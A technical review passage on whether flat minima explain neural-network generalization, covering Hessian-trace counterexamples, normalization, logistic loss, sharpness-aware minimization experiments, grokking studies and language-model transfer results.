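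**Four neurons that compute the rule.** For each of the four combinations of signs s and t, the network has a neuron

r·relu(s·x₁ + t·x₂ − 1)

with output weight st/r. If x₁ = s and x₂ = t, the expression in brackets is 1. Otherwise it is −1 or −3. So exactly one neuron fires on every input, and the network's output is x₁x₂. It makes no errors at all.

In both networks, exactly one neuron fires on each training example, with hⱼ = r and |aⱼ| = 1/r. Each example therefore contributes (d + 1)/r² + r² = 2√(d + 1), and both traces equal the lower bound of about 22.3. The trace is the same whether a neuron fires on one example or on a quarter of all inputs. The preprint and the published version both give r = (d² + 1)^(1/4) for the four-neuron network. That appears to be a misprint, since it would make the trace about 62 at d = 30.

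If every training input is a corner of the convex hull of the training inputs, there is a solution of minimum trace that memorizes the training set. For each input, some hyperplane separates it from all the others, and a neuron with a bias can have that hyperplane as its firing boundary. Inputs from {−1, 1}^d always meet this condition because they are corners of a cube. The theorem also covers deeper networks with biases in the first layer. For labels of ±1 on the cube, the lowest trace with D layers is 2D(d + 1)^(1/D), or about 18.8 for three layers at d = 30.

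### What normalization changes

With simplified BatchNorm, a network can have a smaller trace if its neurons each fire on many examples. Suppose a neuron fires on only one of n training examples. Its root mean square is its output on that example divided by √n, so its normalized output there is √n. The derivatives with respect to aⱼ and γⱼ alone contribute 2Σⱼ(aⱼ² + γⱼ²) to the trace, and this sum is at least 4Σⱼ|aⱼγⱼ|. A memorizing solution needs |aⱼγⱼ| = 1/√n for each of its n neurons, so its trace is at least 4√n. Four neurons that each fire on a quarter of the examples need |aⱼγⱼ| = 1/2, and their trace can come arbitrarily close to 8.

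Wen and colleagues proved that, under a strong condition on the training set, near-flattest networks of this kind must follow the rule. For any tolerance ε, if the trace is close enough to its lower limit, the output is within ε of x₁x₂ on every possible input. Each neuron also puts almost none of its weight on the irrelevant coordinates. The theorem covers near-flattest networks because the trace has no minimum. Its first-layer part keeps shrinking as the first-layer parameters grow.

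The condition requires training examples to come in groups of four, with each setting of the last d − 2 coordinates appearing with all four combinations of x₁ and x₂. The differences between these settings must span all d − 2 dimensions. At d = 30 this takes at least 29 settings and 116 examples, for which the memorizing solution's trace is at least 43. A random sample of that size would almost never contain such complete groups. Wen and colleagues suspect that the condition is mainly a technical requirement of the proof, but the theorem is much narrower than the one for networks without biases.

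With simplified LayerNorm, the flattest networks can again fail to generalize. If only one neuron fires on an example, dividing the layer's outputs by their norm makes that neuron's output 1, however strongly it fires. Small changes to the first layer then have no effect on the network's output, and only the output weight contributes to the trace. The lowest possible trace is exactly 2, and both a memorizing solution and a four-neuron network that computes the rule reach it. The memorizing solution is again wrong on every unseen input, while the four-neuron network makes no errors.

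### Logistic loss

Most classifiers use logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), instead of squared error. The theorems of Wen and colleagues also hold for this loss if training uses label smoothing, which replaces each certain label with a probability slightly below 1. The best output on each example is then finite, and the trace is proportional to the one for squared error.

Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, and flatness becomes an even weaker guarantee. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, considered n evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 with any labels at all. They constructed a two-layer network whose output has the right sign and size γ on every training example. The top eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most of order

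(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For n = 100, this expression falls from about 4.5 at γ = 10 to 0.00000003 at γ = 30. The network becomes flatter as its outputs grow, because the logistic loss hardly curves where the output is already large and correct. If the labels are random noise, the network fits the noise and still becomes arbitrarily flat. They measure sharpness by the top eigenvalue, but the trace has the same problem for a network of fixed width, because it can't exceed that eigenvalue times the number of parameters. Earlier work by Qiao and colleagues had shown that with squared error, by contrast, one-dimensional networks of this type must be sharp to fit noisy labels.

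Qiao and Wang also found conditions that prevent overfitting. If the parameters stay bounded, as weight decay encourages, the gap between training and test loss is bounded too. Flatness helps in regions where the predicted probabilities are not close to 0 or 1, because the loss still curves there and a low eigenvalue forces the learned function to be smooth. They proved nearly optimal error rates between the leftmost and rightmost of these uncertain regions. This result assumes that training has already found a solution whose test loss approaches the best possible value as the data grow, and flatness makes it approach that value faster.

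### The reply for Gaussian inputs

The main reply to the counterexample with biases is that it relies on unusual data. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, argue that it depends on discrete inputs, and they prove a positive result for Gaussian ones. Their main assumptions are:

- The number of training examples equals the input dimension, n = d.
- The network has two layers, no biases and a width m of at least 2n. Its activation can be ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative inputs) or the square, among others.
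- The label is a sum of a few functions, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. A network with small output weights can approximate this sum with an error that shrinks faster than 1/√(mn).
- The label noise shrinks faster than 1/√(mn) as well.

The last two conditions are strict. With n = 100 and m = 200, 1/√(mn) is about 0.007, while the labels have size around 1.

To remove the effect of rescaling, Vardhan and colleagues compare networks at the lowest trace that rescaling can give them. For ReLU networks with input weights of length 1, this trace is about √d Σⱼ|aⱼ|, which matches the bound for networks without biases on the two-coordinate rule. Their first theorems concern bad interpolating models whose neurons point almost perpendicular to the relevant directions. Even after the best rescaling, the trace of such a ReLU network is at least of order √n times the lowest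 possible value.

By their main theorem, the flattest interpolating models have a test error within order n^(−min(1/2, ε₁, ε₂)) of the best possible. Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the extra powers of n by which the approximation error and the noise shrink faster than 1/√(mn). If both are 0.1, the bound falls only as n^(−0.1), which is still about 0.25 at a million examples.

The formal statement is also narrower than "all flattest models", because it requires every output weight to be at most a specified multiple of 1/m. For ReLU, one neuron with output weight 1 is exactly as flat as m copies of it with output weight 1/m, so the theorem does not cover some of the flattest ReLU networks.

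The reply doesn't remove the counterexample for ReLU networks with biases. The memorizing theorem also applies to the Gaussian inputs that Vardhan and colleagues consider, with n = d. They say these inputs are unlikely to all be corners of their convex hull, but d Gaussian points in d dimensions almost surely form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and each of those points is a corner. At d = 30, a memorizing neuron that points toward its training example typically fires only on inputs about 5.5 standard deviations out in that direction, so the network outputs 0 on almost all new data. Vardhan and colleagues extend their results to networks with biases, but not for activations that are zero on a whole half-line, such as ReLU.

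They acknowledge a second limitation, which is that their bounds hold with high probability for a single network and not for all the flattest networks at once. This matters because the neurons of a memorizing network depend on the training data. When the number of examples n equals the input dimension d, such a network doesn't need biases. Gaussian inputs are then almost surely linearly independent, so for each example there is a ReLU neuron without a bias that is active on that example and no other. A network of these neurons can reach the Cauchy–Schwarz minimum for any labels. The positive theorem of Wen and colleagues excludes this case because it requires the number of examples to exceed the dimension by at least a logarithmic factor.

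Vardhan and colleagues also ran simulations with d = 100, n = 500 and 5,000 neurons. They drew the first-layer weights at random, with varying alignment to the relevant directions, and then computed the output weights that gave the lowest trace. Flatter networks had lower test error for every activation they tried when the label depended on five directions, and for every activation except ReLU when it depended on one. In the one-direction case, the flattest ReLU network did not generalize. The flattest network also had a high test error when the label depended on half of the input dimensions, which their theory doesn't cover. Because they drew the first-layer weights at random, they didn't search for networks that fit their neurons to individual training examples.

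## Whether low sharpness is why SAM generalizes

Wen and colleagues found that 1-SAM generalizes in three of their four small architectures, including one where some of the flattest networks fail on almost every new input. In the fourth, 1-SAM reaches nearly the lowest possible sharpness but generalizes much worse than gradient descent with weight decay. Low sharpness therefore can't be the whole reason SAM generalizes, though the experiments don't show what else is involved.

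### Training the four architectures

The networks had 500 hidden neurons and learned the rule y = x₁x₂ from 100 random examples, each with d = 30 coordinates. For the two architectures without normalization, Wen and colleagues also ran full-batch gradient descent with weight decay as a baseline.

| Architecture | 1-SAM on new inputs | Gradient descent with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Perfect | Perfect |
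| Biases | Much worse than the baseline | Sharper network, better on new inputs |
| Simplified BatchNorm | Good | Not run |
| Simplified LayerNorm | Almost perfect | Not run |

(Two section headings in the preprint reverse the outcomes for biases and LayerNorm, but its results table and text agree with the table here.)

Without biases, both methods generalized perfectly at a size where the theorem guarantees little. Weight decay also lowered the trace, although it penalizes only the size of the parameters. This fits the proof, which ties the trace to the size of the weights in this architecture, but it also means the experiment can't separate the effect of flatness from that of small weights.

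With simplified BatchNorm, SAM found the two relevant coordinates. Each column of the first-layer weight matrix holds the weights on one coordinate. The columns for x₁ and x₂ had lengths of about 42.5, and none of the other 28 was longer than 5.65. The largest neuron had weights of 18.58 and −18.58 on x₁ and x₂, and its weights on everything else had a combined length of 0.02. SAM succeeded on an ordinary random sample without the complete groups of four that the theorem requires, which supports the suspicion that this condition is mainly technical.

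With biases, SAM's network was much flatter than the baseline's but performed much worse on new inputs, and its performance on them began to decline after 4,000 passes over the data. SAM did find a flat solution. Wen and colleagues report that the trace came close to its lower bound in every experiment where they could calculate that bound exactly.

With simplified LayerNorm, as with BatchNorm, SAM could lower the trace just by enlarging the first-layer parameters. To limit this, Wen and colleagues started one run with first-layer parameters 100 times smaller than usual and capped the size of those parameters in another. Both networks generalized almost perfectly.

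The pattern held in several variations. With biases, SAM also failed when the neurons used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU for which no theorem guarantees that a flattest solution memorizing the data exists. SAM did much worse than weight decay in a three-layer network with biases in the first layer. Logistic loss with label smoothing gave similar results in all four architectures. When Wen and colleagues drew inputs from a ten-dimensional ball and labeled them |x₁| − |x₂|, the network without biases again generalized much better than the one with them.

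### What the LayerNorm result rules out

Wen and colleagues had expected SAM to fail wherever some of the flattest minimizers generalize poorly. Flatness could then still have explained SAM's success, because SAM would work only where all the flattest minimizers generalize. But the LayerNorm network has some that generalize poorly, and SAM still finds a solution that generalizes.

If two networks have the same trace, the trace can't explain why SAM finds one rather than the other. Reducing sharpness could still be part of the explanation, since SAM's starting point and path may lead it to a flattest network that generalizes before it comes near one that doesn't. It is also unclear whether SAM is responsible for the choice, because no LayerNorm run used plain gradient descent. The architecture and the small initial parameters remain possible explanations. All of this evidence comes from simple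 rules and networks with two or three layers.

Low sharpness doesn't explain generalization in networks with biases even when sharpness is measured by the top eigenvalue instead of the trace. At d = 30 and n = 100, the flattest memorizing solution has 100 nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, each about 0.22. In the four-neuron network that computes the rule, at least one neuron fires on 25 or more examples. The curvature along that neuron's output weight is at least 2.8, so the top eigenvalue is also at least 2.8. Both networks have a trace of about 22.3, but the top eigenvalue is more than ten times as high in the one that generalizes.

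A different function of the same curvatures ranks the two networks the other way. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose the "soft rank" of the Hessian,

Σ h/(h + λ),

where h runs over the eigenvalues and λ is the strength of weight decay. It roughly counts the directions whose curvature is large compared with λ. For a given trace and number of examples, the soft rank is highest when the curvature is spread equally over as many directions as there are examples, which is exactly what the memorizing solution does. So it scores worst among equally flat networks. This is only suggestive, because the main result of Shoham and colleagues concerns large samples and calibrated models, whose predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

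### Proofs that SAM can fail

Wen and colleagues' evidence about where SAM ends up is experimental. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) proved that SAM can fail in a setting simpler than neural networks. Their losses are convex in the parameters, so every local minimum is a global one. The losses are also smooth, meaning that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β. They call a minimum flat if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within some distance of it, which is a much stronger condition than a low trace.

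Even so, they constructed a problem where a flat minimum of the training loss does badly on new data while a sharp one generalizes optimally. They then analyzed two algorithms:

- **Exact sharpness-aware gradient descent** finds the worst point within distance r at each step and uses the gradient there. It provably reaches a flat minimum, but that minimum can generalize badly.
- **SAM**, with its single uphill step of length r, can converge to a sharp minimum. When the problem has no perfectly flat region, its loss on new data after T steps can be at least of order η²r²T, where η is the learning rate.

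With β = 1, η = 1, r = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the expression η²r²T equals 1. The bound on SAM's training loss is of order 1/(ηT) + r², which equals 0.0002 here. SAM can therefore fit the training data almost perfectly and still have a large loss on new data. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalize optimally in the same setting.

This doesn't contradict the proofs that SAM reduces sharpness, because those proofs are about a different limit. They fix one loss function and then let the learning rate and perturbation radius shrink, and how small these must be depends on the loss. Schliserman and colleagues allow a learning rate as large as 1/β and choose the worst loss for it. The earlier proofs also assume that the minimizers form a smooth surface, with the loss curving upward in every direction off it. In Schliserman and colleagues' example, the minimizers fill a solid region of zero loss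 with an edge, and the loss has no curvature inside that region.

These constructions rule out a general guarantee based only on SAM's update and the existence of flat minima. But they are worst cases, and the training loss of a neural network is not convex, so they don't show that SAM usually generalizes worse than SGD.

### The dispute over grokking

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and does poorly on new data, then much later, often suddenly, begins to generalize. Because the two stages are far apart in time, researchers can check whether the solution becomes flat when the network begins to generalize.

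Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argue that flatness is necessary for generalization. They use a measure called relative flatness, which combines the curvature in the last layer's weights with the size of those weights. Despite the name, high values mean a sharp network. In a small transformer learning modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number), the measure stayed high while the model memorized and fell when it began to generalize.

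Han and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a reward for sharpness. It still fitted nearly all the training images, but its accuracy on held-out images was about 60%, compared with 78% for normal training. When they removed the reward after 200 passes through the training data, accuracy recovered to about 78%. They conclude that flatness may be necessary for generalization, but not that it is sufficient.

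The recovery is weak evidence for this, because they also reset the learning rate and added weight decay when they removed the reward. The reward also encourages large last-layer weights and uncertain predictions, either of which could reduce accuracy without sharpness being the cause. One of their runs is evidence against this. With a reward a tenth as strong, the network stayed sharp by their measure, but its accuracy was only slightly below 78%.

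Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a further problem: the upper bound on relative flatness that Han and colleagues rewarded can change when the network's predictions do not. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but can make the bound arbitrarily large. In 45 pairs of networks with matching predictions, Opazo used such a shift to make the bound 100 times as large in one network of each pair. After one training step with the reward, the two networks' predictions differed in every pair.

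The shift was deliberately extreme. The bound was only 10% to 12% too high when Opazo began training ordinary image networks. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, Opazo found that the reward lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average and that accuracy recovered after the reward was removed. The runs did not settle whether relative flatness itself is necessary.

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) used SAM to push training in the opposite direction, toward flatter minima. He trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the number pairs for training and the rest for validation. He compared training without regularization, with weight decay, with SAM, and with both. The SAM runs covered nine perturbation radii, and he ran each setting with five random seeds. A run counted as generalizing once its accuracy exceeded 99% on both the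 training and validation pairs.

| Training | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 20 |
| SAM alone | 0 of 180 |
| Weight decay, with or without SAM | 198 of 200 |

SAM alone produced very flat networks. In the one-layer model for addition modulo 97, the top eigenvalue averaged about 0.00001 at the largest radius, compared with 0.16 for weight decay alone. Validation accuracy was 34% with SAM and almost 100% with weight decay.

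Part of this flatness probably comes from confident predictions. Cross-entropy, the multiclass version of logistic loss, also flattens as correct outputs grow, and without weight decay nothing limits that growth. The networks trained without weight decay also memorized the training data, and their average top eigenvalue was about 90 times lower than with weight decay. Harwani's result is therefore a clear counterexample to the claim that a low top eigenvalue is enough for generalization, but a measure that corrects for confidence might still distinguish the two kinds of network.

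Han and colleagues never called flatness sufficient for generalization, so SAM's failure alone doesn't contradict them. The sharper networks that generalized are a better test of their claim. In the same one-layer model, relative flatness, which is higher for sharper networks, averaged 27 in the unregularized networks, which memorized, and 741 in those trained with weight decay and SAM at radius 1, which had almost perfect validation accuracy. So a network can generalize without being flatter than one that memorizes, even by the measure Han and colleagues prefer.

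SAM did speed up the transition when combined with weight decay. The largest speedup was 3.99 times, at radius 1, where the one-layer model for addition modulo 97 generalized after about 2,800 passes over the data on average, instead of 11,200 with weight decay alone. The best speedups for the two-layer models were 2.0 and 1.6 times. Once SAM's extra gradient computations are counted, the largest speedup is only about twofold, and the two-layer models gained nothing.

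It is also unclear whether flatter solutions caused the speedup. In the fastest setting, the final networks were sharper than those trained with weight decay alone, with an average top eigenvalue of 0.73 compared with 0.16. Harwani proposes that SAM makes memorizing minima unstable once weight decay has reduced the weights enough, so training leaves those minima sooner. His stability proof covers a small ReLU network under a quadratic approximation, and he notes that the same thresholds need not hold for transformers.

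### Why weight decay can separate equally flat networks

Harwani's small network also suggests why weight decay works when flatness doesn't. He starts from essentially the same two equally flat solutions as Wen and colleagues. The solution that memorizes needs many more neurons, each with large weights to make it selective.

When d = 30 and n = 100, the sum of all squared parameters at the scale with the lowest trace is about 485,000 for his memorizing solution and 68 for the four-neuron network. Weight decay therefore strongly favors the network that generalizes.

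Most of that gap comes from making each neuron silent on every input except one. To memorize the training set, a neuron only needs to be silent on the other 99 examples. In most random training sets of this size, no two inputs have an inner product above 20, so the neuron for example i can be

relu(r(xᵢ·x − 21)/9)

with output weight yᵢ/r and r = 31^(1/4). Its output on its own example is still r, so the trace doesn't change. The 100 neurons together now have a squared norm of about 3,300, and the network still outputs 0 on about 99.7% of all inputs. Weight decay still favors the four-neuron network, by a factor of nearly 50 instead of 7,000.

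This agrees with the experiments of Wen and colleagues on networks with biases, where weight decay gave a sharper network that did better on new inputs. It doesn't explain the LayerNorm result, because those SAM runs used no weight decay.

### Evidence for flatness from language models

Some of the better evidence for flatness also comes from Ma's group. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie, Li and Ma studied why language models that are equally good at filling in missing words, the task they were first trained on, can differ when adapted to another task.

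They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss and produce as much new text as they needed. This made overfitting to a limited training set unimportant. Among models close to the lowest loss, those with a smaller trace did better on later tasks in three comparisons:

- **Training method.** Two transformers with 235 million parameters both reached a loss of 3.20. The normally trained one had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7% on the later task. The other had an extra training objective designed to harm later performance, and it had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2%.
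- **Model size.** As the models grew, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To make the traces comparable, Liu and colleagues treated each small model as a special case of a larger one.
- **Training time.** After the loss had leveled off, further training continued to lower the trace. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one kind of artificial text and by 4.0 points on another.

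The theory resembles the one for label noise, but without any added noise. Even a perfect model can't be certain of a missing word, so the gradients from individual examples don't vanish at the minimum, and their covariance equals the Hessian. Liu and colleagues used this to prove that, as the learning rate shrinks, ordinary SGD drifts along the set of minimizers toward a smaller Hessian trace. Their experiments used AdamW, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

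They also proved that the flattest solution has useful features in a toy language of balanced brackets. A one-layer transformer first learns to fill in a missing bracket, and the later task is to compute the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets in any sequence. If the transformer is the flattest one that solves the first task, retraining only its output layer on n examples solves the later task exactly, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

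Many other solutions use random features, with neurons of opposite sign that fire together and partly cancel. Each of these neurons adds to the trace, so the flattest solution avoids the cancellation. Memorizing each sentence with its own neuron would also avoid it, but this network can't do that because it has no biases. Swapping all the brackets in a sentence reverses the sign of a neuron's input, so a neuron that doesn't fire on one sentence generally fires on the swapped version and can't respond to just one sentence.

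Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2024), in *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, cite the language-model results as a reason to measure flatness by the trace. The language-model results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, because they concern how well features transfer to another task, not how well a network generalizes from a limited training set. The language-model experiments also don't test SAM. They show a correlation, and each comparison changed more than flatness. For example, the objective designed to harm later performance could have lowered accuracy directly and raised the trace as a side effect.
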